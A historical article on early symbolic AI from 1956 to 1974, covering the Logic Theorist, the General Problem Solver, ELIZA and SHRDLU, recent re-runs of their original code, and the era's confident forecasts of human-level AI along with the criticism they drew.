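# The golden age of AI, 1956–1974: early successes and confident predictions

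## How the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver searched for answers

Later writers called the years from 1956 to about 1974 the golden age of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers at a handful of mostly American laboratories wrote the first programs that proved theorems, solved puzzles and answered questions in English. Several of the laboratories' leaders expected machines to match human intelligence within a generation. In the early 1970s, funders in Britain and the United States cut back their support.

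The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, a mathematician there, had used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the funding proposal he wrote in 1955 with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They planned to work from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and Minsky later started an AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and McCarthy then left to found another at Stanford. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh the third centre.

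Most of the work at all three places was symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols, such as formulas or words, using explicit rules that people wrote. The rival approach was to train a network, such as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which adjusted numerical weights in response to examples.

The rules of logic, like those of chess, determine which steps are legal but not which are useful. Taking every legal step from the starting point, then every legal step from each result, and so on, produces a branching set of possibilities called a search tree. With ten choices at each step, the tree holds a million paths after six steps and a trillion after twelve. This exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger or a solution gets longer is called combinatorial explosion. The JOHNNIAC, the computer that ran the Logic Theorist, carried out about 15,000 operations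 a second. Even at one operation per path, far fewer than a real program would need, it would have taken just over a minute to search the million paths and about two years to search the trillion.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that cuts down the search by trying promising steps first or skipping others. It does not guarantee a solution, because it may skip a necessary step.

### The Logic Theorist

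Newell and Simon wrote their first program with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. According to *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026), the group began with chess, decided in October 1955 to try geometry, and soon switched to symbolic logic because it did not require them to simulate diagrams and eyesight. Edward Feigenbaum, then an undergraduate in Simon's class, remembered Simon walking in after the Christmas break and announcing that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine".

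The Logic Theorist worked on theorems from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. That chapter proves theorems about "not", "or" and "implies" from five axioms. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) judged these problems to be about as difficult as those in high school geometry.

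The Logic Theorist worked backward from the theorem it had to prove toward formulas already in its memory. It could finish a proof outright by substitution if the formula it had to prove was a special case of an axiom or an earlier theorem, with other expressions in place of the letters. When substitution failed, the program tried detachment. To prove B, it looked for a theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. For a formula of the form "a implies c", it could also use chaining. If it already had "a implies b", its new problem was to prove "b implies c"; if it had "b implies c", its new problem was to prove "a implies b".

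Theorem *2.01 (the star and the first digit give the chapter) needs only substitution. It reads "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", or in plain English, a statement that implies its own falsehood is false. The whole proof runs:

1. Axiom *1.2: (p or p) implies p.
2. Put not-p for p throughout: (not-p or not-p) implies not-p.
3. By definition, "p implies q" is short for "not-p or q". So "not-p or not-p" is the same thing as "p implies not-p", and line 2 becomes: (p implies not-p) implies not-p.

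The program found the substitution not-p by comparing the theorem with the axiom piece by piece. The right-hand side is p in the axiom and not-p in the theorem, so no other substitution could work. Shrager (2026) printed a trace of a 1963 version doing this proof, which took one subproblem and two attempts at substitution. The paper by Moews and Shrager replaces that March account, which was also called *Executable Archaeology*.

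Theorem *2.08, "p implies p", gave the program more trouble, as Newell and his colleagues describe in their 1958 paper. Substitution failed because no stored theorem was similar enough to the target. Detachment then found a theorem that can be rewritten as "p implies (p implies p)". To get "p implies p" from it, the program would have had to prove p, which is impossible because p can stand for any sentence. Later in the search, the program tried chaining. It had already stored "p implies (p or p)", so it only had to prove "(p or p) implies p", which is axiom *1.2 again. A person would see at once that trying to prove p is hopeless, but the program still added it to its list of subproblems, and on harder theorems such lists grew long.

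The Logic Theorist used several methods to limit its searches. Before starting, it computed a crude description of each stored theorem (how many levels deep it was, how many distinct variables it had, and how many places those variables filled). It then attempted substitution only in theorems whose descriptions resembled the target's, about one in ten. Describing the axioms took about twenty seconds and saved about a third of the later computing time.

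The alternative was to generate valid proofs in a fixed order, without looking at the target, until one happened to end in the right formula. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the joke about monkeys who type out all the books in the museum. In 1958 they estimated that the best exhaustive method they had devised would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. The comparison is fair but limited, because exhaustive search is a very crude method. The logician Hao Wang soon afterwards wrote a program that proved all the theorems of propositional logic in *Principia* within minutes, using a systematic procedure designed for that branch of logic. The Logic Theorist therefore showed that heuristics can beat blind enumeration, but not that they were the best way to do propositional logic. Finding the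 best way was not the main aim of Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wanted to learn how people solve problems.

*Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1957) reports the experiments on the JOHNNIAC. The program tried to prove the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order and succeeded with 38. About half the proofs took less than a minute each, most of the rest took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time needed rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each extra step in the proof.

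Much of this success depended on the order of the theorems, which Whitehead and Russell had chosen so that each built on earlier ones. Newell and his colleagues tested this on theorem *2.12. With all the earlier theorems in memory, the program found a one-step proof in about ten seconds. With only the axioms, it found no proof. With the axioms and one earlier theorem, *2.03, as a hint, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes, so two more steps made the search take about ninety times as long.

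Giving the Logic Theorist more theorems could also slow it down. It took about 45 minutes to prove theorem *2.48 when it could use every earlier theorem, but about 15 minutes when it had only the axioms and theorem *2.16. Each stored theorem adds another branch to try, so extra theorems can lengthen the search even when they allow a shorter proof.

The program's best-known result is its proof of theorem *2.85, which was outside the batch of 52. The proof was shorter and more direct than the one in *Principia*, and Russell was delighted when Simon showed it to him. A short note on the proof listed the Logic Theorist as co-author, but according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was unwilling to publish a paper that a machine had co-written. Results like these were the evidence Simon and Newell had when they made their well-known predictions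 in 1957.

### What the original code does when it runs

Moews and Shrager report that the Logic Theorist was not yet completely running on a computer when the Dartmouth workshop met, although popular accounts often have Newell and Simon arriving with a finished program. The version that Newell and Simon published in 1956 was in a language for an imaginary machine and could only be run by hand, with Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students each playing a component. A version for a real computer, the JOHNNIAC, produced its first machine proof in August 1956.

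Seventy years later Moews typed in the 1956 listing, wrote an interpreter for its imaginary machine, and ran the program. This was very probably the first time a computer, rather than people, had executed it. It proved 40 of the 52 theorems. A 1963 version, which Einar Stefferud had written at RAND to teach the language IPL-V, proved 33, plus two doubtful cases. One of these is *2.13, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had explained their program could not prove. Stefferud's version proves it with a chaining rule that is not valid in general but does no harm here. The other, *2.2, rests on a questionable substitution.

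The versions that scored 40, 38 and 33 had different stopping rules, so the scores don't show that the program got worse over time. Moews let the 1956 program try 50 substitutions before it stopped opening new subproblems. The 1963 version also had limits on subproblems and total effort, and the 1957 paper does not seem to give its limits. Moews also had to fix the 1956 code, which looped endlessly because it tried to replace a variable with an expression containing that same variable, and rewrite parts of the chaining method.

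Even so, the run settles some points that had rested on testimony. The published program could find the steps of a proof and report that a proof existed, but it could not print one, so Moews had to add that. In May 1956 Newell and Simon had written that hand simulation suggested their program would prove the theorems of the chapter. It would have proved most of them, but the repaired code fails on 12 of the first 52 at the limit Moews used. This may be the field's earliest example of a forecast that went somewhat beyond a real achievement.

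### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's heuristics came from its designers' reflections on their own thinking and applied only to logic. To improve on them, Newell, Shaw and Simon asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, then wrote a new program to match what the students said and wrote down. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) presented the program in Paris as the General Problem Solver, or GPS.

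GPS represented every problem as states and operators. A state (the paper's term is "object") might be a chess position or a formula. An operator turns one state into another, as a legal move or a rule of algebra does. The program's main heuristic was means-ends analysis, which meant finding a difference between the present state and the goal, then applying an operator known to reduce it. The paper's example is a father who wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start, so he needs a battery, which a repair shop can supply. He has to tell the shop that he needs one, so he looks for a telephone.

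GPS does this with three kinds of goal. To transform one state into another, it compares them, picks the most important difference, and sets up the goal of reducing it. To reduce a difference, it looks in a table that lists which operators affect which differences, and sets up the goal of applying one of those operators. To apply an operator, it checks whether the current state has the right form. If not, GPS sets up the goal of transforming the state into that form, and the cycle begins again one level down.

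A short puzzle from the 1959 paper illustrates the cycle. The task is to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

| Present state | Difference from the goal | Operator applied |
|---|---|---|
| R and (not-P implies Q) | R stands on the left instead of the right | swap the two sides of "and" |
| (not-P implies Q) and R | "implies" where the goal has "or" | rewrite "A implies B" as "not-A or B" |
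| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | swap the two sides of "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | none | |

(In the second row A is not-P, so the rule yields "not-not-P", and the two nots cancel.)

The table omits a false start in the second row, where GPS first picked a different operator, one that rewrites "or" in terms of "and". That operator could only be applied to an expression with an "or", and the lack of an "or" was the difference GPS was trying to remove. GPS rejects a new subgoal that is no easier than the goal it came from, so it dropped the operator and took the next one in the list. Counting that false start, the puzzle took 16 goals and subgoals. A trigonometric identity, (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, took 33. Newell and his colleagues warn that their printed examples stay close to the successful path and underplay the amount of trial and error.

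With means-ends analysis, GPS looked only one step ahead, so Newell, Shaw and Simon added a planning method. GPS would remove details from a problem (in logic, it ignored the order of the symbols and the difference between "and", "or" and "implies"), solve the simplified version, and use that solution as an outline for solving the original. This can shorten a search enormously. With ten choices per step, a twelve-step search has a trillion paths, while two six-step searches have two million between them. But a plan made without the details can fail when they are restored. In their published example, the first plan failed and the program had to try its second.

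The 1959 paper calls GPS "general" because its problem-solving method was separate from the subject matter, so the same method could serve logic and trigonometry. For each new task, people still had to decide what counted as a state, write out the operators, name the differences worth noticing, and rank those differences from hardest to easiest. For logic, Newell, Shaw and Simon also filled in the table linking differences to operators, although they thought a program could work it out for itself. For trigonometry, they built the freedom to reorder and regroup terms into the notation, so GPS did not have to handle those steps. The program lacked the kind of advice a teacher gives, such as reducing everything to sines and cosines. Its designers hoped it would learn such things, but they had only begun to work on this.

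The widest trial came a decade later. In *GPS*, a book that grew out of a 1966 thesis at Carnegie, Ernst and Newell (1969) tested a revised program on eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration, parsing a sentence, and getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. It solved examples of nearly all of them (one, the walk across the seven bridges of Königsberg, has no solution). No earlier program had shown as much generality, but the examples were small, and the people who prepared them did a good part of the work.

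The Tower of Hanoi, another of the eleven problems, shows how much GPS depended on the information people gave it. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. If someone tells GPS that a misplaced disk is a difference, and that larger disks are harder differences, means-ends analysis leads straight to the answer with hardly any search. To move the largest disk, GPS must first clear the smaller ones off it, and to do that, it must first clear the smaller ones off the next largest. If the disks were ranked the other way round, the program would put the smallest in place first and have to undo that move again and again. The ranking is the insight a person needs to solve the puzzle, and GPS was given it in advance.

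Newell seems to have seen the difficulty as clearly as anyone. Carnegie Institute of Technology's *Computer Science 1966 Research Review* (1966), a report on work that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was by then supporting, included his essay on how to represent problems. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) says that after the first programs he turned to the limitations and inflexibilities that kept them from growing into a general theory of the mind. He was still working on that in 1990.

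## How ELIZA and SHRDLU handled English

The Logic Theorist and GPS worked on formulas that people had already put into the right notation. Two programs from MIT became famous for seeming to handle ordinary English without such preparation. ELIZA, by Joseph Weizenbaum, rearranged the user's words according to stored patterns. SHRDLU, by the doctoral student Terry Winograd, turned each sentence into a small program and ran it on a model of toy blocks.

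### ELIZA and the DOCTOR script

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966 on a time-sharing computer, which let many people work at once from typewriter terminals. The program only matched and rearranged text, using rules and wording from a separate script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their statements back to them. Weizenbaum (1966) explained that he chose this setting because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking.

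ELIZA read a sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a list of keywords, about fifty in the largest script Weizenbaum had tried. Some keywords ranked above others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind. So the program could reply "Who in particular are you thinking of" instead of "You say you know everybody laughed at you". As it read, it also swapped pronouns ("I" became "you", "my" became "your"). Once it had found a keyword, it discarded everything after the next comma or full stop.

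Each keyword had a list of patterns, which Weizenbaum called decomposition rules, for cutting the sentence into numbered pieces. Each pattern had its own reassembly rules, which were replies with a gap for one or more of the pieces. Weizenbaum's example is the sentence "You are very helpful", with "you" as the keyword:

1. The pronoun swap turns the sentence into "I are very helpful".
2. The first pattern for "you" requires the words "I remind you of". It doesn't match.
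3. The next pattern is any words, then "I are", then any words. It matches, and the four pieces are nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
4. The first reply listed under that pattern is "What makes you think I am", followed by piece 4.
5. ELIZA types "What makes you think I am very helpful".

Each time this pattern matched, the program used the next reply on the list, so it didn't repeat one until it had used them all.

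Piece 4 could have been anything, since the program never examined it. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original program, once running again, answered "your foot itches" with "Why are you concerned over my foot itches". The pattern was written for a noun after "your" but had no way to check for one.

If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA could reply with a stock remark such as "Please go on" or use something the user had typed earlier. Whenever "my" was the top keyword in a sentence, the program stored a reworded copy for later. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman says early on that her boyfriend made her come to the session. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do "with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The program produced this seemingly insightful reply by taking the oldest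 sentence from its store.

### What Weizenbaum wanted to show

Weizenbaum opened his paper by remarking that a program stops seeming intelligent once someone explains how it works, and he hoped his explanation of ELIZA would have that effect. It had less effect than he wanted. He reported that some people who tried the program were "very hard to convince" that it was not human. Others knew what it was and confided in it anyway, as IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, exchanged a few lines with it and then asked him to leave the room.

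Later writers used the term "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to credit a program with understanding because its output reads like the writing of someone who understands. People still use the term for reactions to current language models, although these models can do far more than ELIZA could.

Weizenbaum was already worried in 1966, because people were increasingly basing important decisions on computer output and ELIZA had shown how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding. "A certain danger lurks there", he wrote. By 1976 he was arguing that people should not give some kinds of work to computers at all.

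Weizenbaum also argued that keeping a conversation going proves little, and that a program should be tested on whether it can draw valid conclusions from what it is told. If a man says he is not married and later mentions his wife, for example, the program should infer that he may be widowed, divorced or confused. ELIZA couldn't do this because it discarded nearly everything the user typed. It also hid its failures to understand, whereas a useful program would have to reveal them so that people could supply the missing information.

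In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum was building a platform for experiments on how people interpret machines, and that DOCTOR was only the demonstration, not the goal, as is usually assumed. There is good evidence for this. The full title of the 1966 paper calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. The paper also proposes experiments, such as making the script gradually worse to find out when users stop believing that a person is typing. An outline signed by Weizenbaum, which researchers recently found among his papers at MIT, describes more experiments on misunderstanding. He never carried them out, though a group at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA to study conversation between two parties.

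Shrager goes further in the subtitle and says that ELIZA "was not intended as a chatbot at all". That seems too strong, because Weizenbaum hoped in the same 1966 paper that a later version would become "an interesting and even useful conversational partner". He probably intended ELIZA partly as a chatbot.

### The original program runs again

Hardly anyone saw ELIZA's original code for about fifty years. Soon after Weizenbaum's paper came out, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a copy in Lisp. It spread through universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, so many people believed that Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in Lisp. He had actually used the language MAD with SLIP, his own list-processing package. Moews and Shrager trace SLIP to the languages that Newell, Shaw and Simon invented for the Logic Theorist. In 1977 a magazine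 printed a short version of ELIZA by Shrager in BASIC, and owners of the first home computers typed it in.

Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original ELIZA code in 2021. On 21 December 2024, Lane and colleagues had it running on an emulated IBM 7094, the model Weizenbaum had used. They had to write several missing functions and correct one wrong character that crashed the program, but about 96% of the running code matches the printout exactly.

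The printout contains an earlier, simpler version of ELIZA than the one Weizenbaum published. It cannot, for instance, try another keyword when the highest-ranked one produces no reply. Running the 1966 script with its misprints corrected, it still reproduced the published conversation except in two places, where the script uses features this version lacks. Most of the conversation therefore needed a simpler program than the paper describes.

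Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady, because a "teacher" could improve it, but he said almost nothing about how. In the recovered program, typing a plus sign stops the conversation and lets the user add or change rules. Lane and colleagues also found a bug that crashes the program if someone types a number, as in "you are 999 today".

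### SHRDLU and its world of blocks

In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, a revised version of his doctoral thesis, Winograd (1971) used ELIZA as an example of what to avoid. He wrote that its answers were often silly because it did not understand what people typed. He believed that a program cannot deal sensibly with language unless it knows something about the subject. Nobody could write down everything about the real world, so he chose a micro-world, a small artificial setting for which a programmer can write down everything the program must know.

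SHRDLU's micro-world contained a table, a box, some coloured blocks and pyramids, and a one-handed robot that existed only as a drawing on a display screen. Each object had a size and a position on a three-dimensional grid, and none could be rotated. An object rested on whatever was directly below its centre, so the program would have treated a bridge across two piers as unsupported. The program began every session with complete and correct information about the scene.

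SHRDLU's parser, the part that works out the grammar of a sentence, was a set of programs for clauses, noun groups and other units. Whenever it completed a unit, the parser could call other routines to check whether the phrase made sense before continuing. Winograd gave the example "He gave the boy plants to water". A reader doesn't stop to consider "boy plants" as a kind of plant, like house plants, and Winograd wanted his program to drop such groupings just as early.

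SHRDLU stored meanings as procedures. "A red block" became a short program that searched the scene for something that was both red and a block. The word "one", as in "the green one", had a longer program that looked back through the conversation for a suitable noun. Winograd also built in some knowledge of how people talk. At one point SHRDLU answers "the green pyramid", and the user asks what colour "it" is. The program looks further back for the meaning of "it", because people don't ask the colour of something that has just been called green.

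SHRDLU carried out commands using PLANNER, a language designed by Carl Hewitt, with a separate program for each kind of goal. Before the hand could grasp a block, it had to be empty and the top of the block had to be clear. To clear the top, the program moved each object on it to the table or, if that failed, somewhere else. If a later step failed, PLANNER went back and tried another option, and nothing moved on the screen until the whole plan worked. GPS had also broken goals into subgoals, but it used one general method for every subject, while Winograd wrote methods specifically for blocks.

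SHRDLU also recorded each of its larger actions, when the action began and ended, and which larger goal it served.

### One command from start to finish

In Winograd's published dialogue, the user types "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". Grammatically, this can mean either to put the blue pyramid that is on the block into the box, or to put the blue pyramid onto the block that is in the box.

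SHRDLU resolves the ambiguity by checking the scene. If the parser groups "the blue pyramid on the block" together, SHRDLU interprets the phrase as a search for a blue pyramid resting on a block. It finds none, so it rejects the grouping. The other reading requires a blue pyramid and a block inside the box, and the program finds both.

SHRDLU then sets the goal of putting that pyramid on that block. It looks for a large enough free space on top of the block. To grasp the pyramid, it must first put down anything in the hand and remove anything on top of the pyramid. It works out where the hand must go, then plans the move and the release. When the plan is complete, the hand on the screen moves and SHRDLU types "OK". It records the action with its times and its reason, in this case the user's request.

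Winograd reported that each sentence took 5 to 20 seconds, with a vocabulary of about 200 words.

### The same hard cases for both programs

A follow-up question makes sense only in light of what came before. In Winograd's dialogue, the user asks when SHRDLU picked up the green pyramid, then repeatedly asks "why?" Each answer moves one step up the program's stored chain of goals. SHRDLU says it picked up the pyramid to get rid of it, which it did to clean off the red cube. It wanted to put the red cube on a large green cube as part of building a stack, and it built the stack "because you asked me to".

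Under the DOCTOR script that Weizenbaum printed, ELIZA would answer the same five questions with the stock replies "Why do you ask", "Does that question interest you", "What is it you really want to know" and the next two on the list. The user would have to leave out the question marks, because the computer treated them as an instruction to delete the line. A patient might find these replies natural, but they contain no information about what happened.

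Some questions assume something false. Winograd's user names the largest block "superblock" and asks why SHRDLU dropped it. The program finds no record of dropping any block and replies that it can't explain "a non-existent event". ELIZA would again ask why the user wanted to know, whether or not anyone had dropped anything. But SHRDLU could catch a false assumption only where its information was complete. It has no complete record of what the user likes, so when he says that he likes blocks that are not red, it accepts the statement.

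As soon as Winograd's user types "does a steeple", SHRDLU interrupts with a message that the word isn't in its vocabulary. The user then defines a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU can report whether the scene contains any steeples and build one on request. It could learn the word only because the user defined it in terms of blocks, and it could not have handled a church steeple.

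ELIZA had no trouble with unfamiliar words, because it copied them into its reply. When Lane and colleagues typed "i want a pony", it replied, "What would it mean to you if you got a pony". It would have handled "steeple" the same way. To a casual user, ELIZA could therefore seem more capable than SHRDLU. Yet SHRDLU came closer to what Weizenbaum had asked for in 1966, a program that shows the limits of its knowledge. When the user asked how many things were "on top of" green cubes, SHRDLU asked whether the phrase meant directly on the surface or anywhere above.

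### From small worlds to large ones

SHRDLU seemed to have wider promise because little of its handling of English was specific to blocks. Winograd wrote that the language programs did not depend on any particular subject and that people had already adapted them to other uses. He imagined people talking to a computer as they would to a research assistant, a librarian or a secretary. One person had built the whole system in less than two years, so it was reasonable to hope that a team could adapt it to a more useful subject. Minsky and Seymour Papert, Winograd's thesis supervisor, made micro-worlds a research strategy at MIT around 1970. They admitted that almost any statement about a micro-world would be false of the real world, but they expected to learn from a collection of micro-worlds.

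Winograd's own figures suggest that adding each new subject to SHRDLU might take a lot of work. The program's general knowledge of English, its grammar and rules of meaning, filled about 22,500 words of computer memory. Its dictionary and knowledge of toy blocks filled another 16,500, nearly three-quarters as much, and covered only one subject.

A harder problem was that SHRDLU's methods relied on complete knowledge of its world. The program could reject a reading of "the blue pyramid on the block" because it knew about every pyramid. In a library or an office, a search may fail only because nobody has told the program about the object, so it needs another way to choose between readings. Often that is general knowledge about people, which a world of blocks doesn't supply. In an example from Winograd's preface, city councilmen refuse to give some women a permit for a demonstration "because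 they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". Readers use what they know about politics to take "they" as the councilmen in the first case and the women in the second.

Winograd also warned that ambiguity could cause a combinatorial explosion in longer sentences. If four words in a sentence have three meanings each, the sentence has 81 possible interpretations. To limit this, he discarded senseless combinations early. "Green" can mean unripe, but only of fruit, so the program can rule out that meaning in "the green ball". Because the program dealt only with toys, it could discard most alternatives quickly. With a larger vocabulary, words would have more meanings, and more of them would make sense.

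In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, Winograd said that he had worked through SHRDLU's famous dialogue very carefully, line by line. The program would probably have answered a question close to one in the dialogue, he said, but he had never tried to make it into something other people could use. The pressure at the time was to produce a demonstration. He thought AI had suffered a good deal from "Potemkin villages", systems that looked good in a demonstration but where "there wasn't enough structure to make it really work more generally".

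## What was predicted, and why ARPA paid for the research

The best-known forecasts of the period came near its start. On 14 November 1957, fifteen months after the Logic Theorist's first machine proof, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. His listeners used mathematics to plan things such as production schedules. He and Newell had worked out the speech together, and they printed it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It made four predictions for the next ten years:

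1. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. In psychology, "most theories" would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

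Simon also said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted, without giving a date, that "in a visible future" they would handle every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

In two 1960 texts about management, Simon gave dates by which he expected machines to be able to do human work. In "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", an essay quoted at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), he wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He thought replacing eyes, hands and legs would take longer than matching the brain's problem-solving, which it would be "surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". In *The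 New Science of Management Decision* (Simon, 1960), he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

People often quote that last sentence from Simon's later book, *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), where it is almost certainly the 1960 forecast reprinted, with a deadline of 1980. The book's date makes it look like a new forecast for 1985. The book consists of three essays, according to *Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems*, a retrospective published twenty years later, and two of them have nearly the same titles as the 1960 texts.

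It is less clear how much Simon meant by "any work". Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, doubts that he meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to list jobs that people would keep. But Simon could consistently expect people to keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them. He was using the economist's idea of comparative advantage, which implies that people keep the jobs where machines beat them by the smallest margin. In the essay on the corporation, he imagined computers a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms would then employ a smaller share of bookkeepers and a larger share of stenographers, even though the computers were better at both jobs.

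Minsky was fairly cautious in 1961, when he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within the lifetime of people then living. In his 1967 textbook *Computation*, he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

The most extreme forecast was attributed to Minsky, who denied making it. In November 1970 *Life* magazine printed *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quotes Minsky as expecting, "in from three to eight years", a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would educate itself to genius level within months. Darrach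 wrote that other researchers thought this a little optimistic and commonly asked for fifteen years.

Minsky protested as soon as the article came out, and in a later interview he called the quotation "made up". There is good reason to believe him. Muehlhauser points out that Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also described watching the robot roll down a corridor and push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, who worked on it, said that his group had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The article also reports that Minsky and Seymour Papert were starting a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert explained that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that Mary, who had a little lamb, didn't have it for lunch. It would be odd for Minsky to expect a machine that could read Shakespeare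 by 1973 when he was just starting work on nursery rhymes.

However, Minsky's later account of his views is hard to check. He said he had agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser could trace that line back only to the late 1970s. It seems best to disregard the *Life* quotation and judge Minsky by what he published in 1967.

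*American Heritage* (2001) quoted Minsky's 1967 forecast with an added boast that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". This looks like a garbled version of another remark in *Life*, that computers might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". That remark gave no date.

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes during the Second World War, guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive growth in science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years. Such a machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.

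Some researchers were still this hopeful in 1972, when the applied mathematician James Lighthill was surveying AI for a British research council. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he said that "able and respected scientists" had written to him that possibilities for the 1980s included "an all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base". They also wrote of machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill did not name the scientists, and he cited their letters as a reason for distrust, so he may have picked the boldest ones.

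### The argument behind the forecasts

Simon based his argument on the idea that thinking is symbol manipulation. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he began to see people and computers this way in the summer of 1954, after learning to program an IBM machine. He and Newell later held that a system that manipulates symbols, such as a digital computer, has everything that general intelligence requires. Claude Shannon, one of the four who had proposed the Dartmouth workshop, accepted in 1961 that a large enough computer could in principle imitate a brain, but he said that someone would first have to describe exactly what the brain does, and that nobody could.

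Simon then argued that programs already did some of this thinking. Besides the Logic Theorist, he cited a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", one that designed small electric motors, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music. He also warned that successful heuristic programs were "still very few" (the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the passage).

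Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, objected to how these programs were described. In *Letter to the Editor* (Bellman, 1958), he joked that would-be prophets should follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never predict that something won't happen. His serious complaint was that it was "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully explaining what the words meant. In their own *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell answered that they meant by these words "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". But the dispute was about whether the words applied to the programs in that sense. The Logic Theorist "learned" by storing theorems it had proved, which is only one of the things people do when they learn mathematics. Someone who heard that machines could already learn, in the full human sense, would naturally think that they would soon have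 other human abilities too.

The argument also assumed that the same methods would work on every other kind of problem. Simon told his audience that most important decisions in business are "ill-structured". An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has to find words rather than numbers and has no exact measure of success. Simon believed that heuristic programs would deal with such problems because people solve them with heuristics too. But the Logic Theorist's problems had exact starting formulas, goals and legal steps, and drafting a sick-leave policy has none of these. Many of Simon's colleagues generalized from chess in a similar way. Feigenbaum later recalled, in a book with the writer Pamela McCorduck, that the early researchers thought understanding great chess playing would take them to the core of human intellectual behaviour.

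Finally, Simon assumed that progress would continue. He based his ten-year deadline on the existing programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". Minsky reasoned similarly in 1961, when he said the IBM 704 was solving problems ten times as hard as it had two or three years earlier.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this assumption in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report he wrote for RAND in 1965. In game playing, translation and problem solving, he saw quick success on simple tasks followed by diminishing returns. If a method that solves the easy cases cannot handle the hard ones, it is a mistake to judge from early success how far away the goal is. Later writers called this the "first-step fallacy". To explain the slowdown, Dreyfus argued that a good chess player notices that part of the board looks promising before working out any moves, and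 that the programs had nothing comparable.

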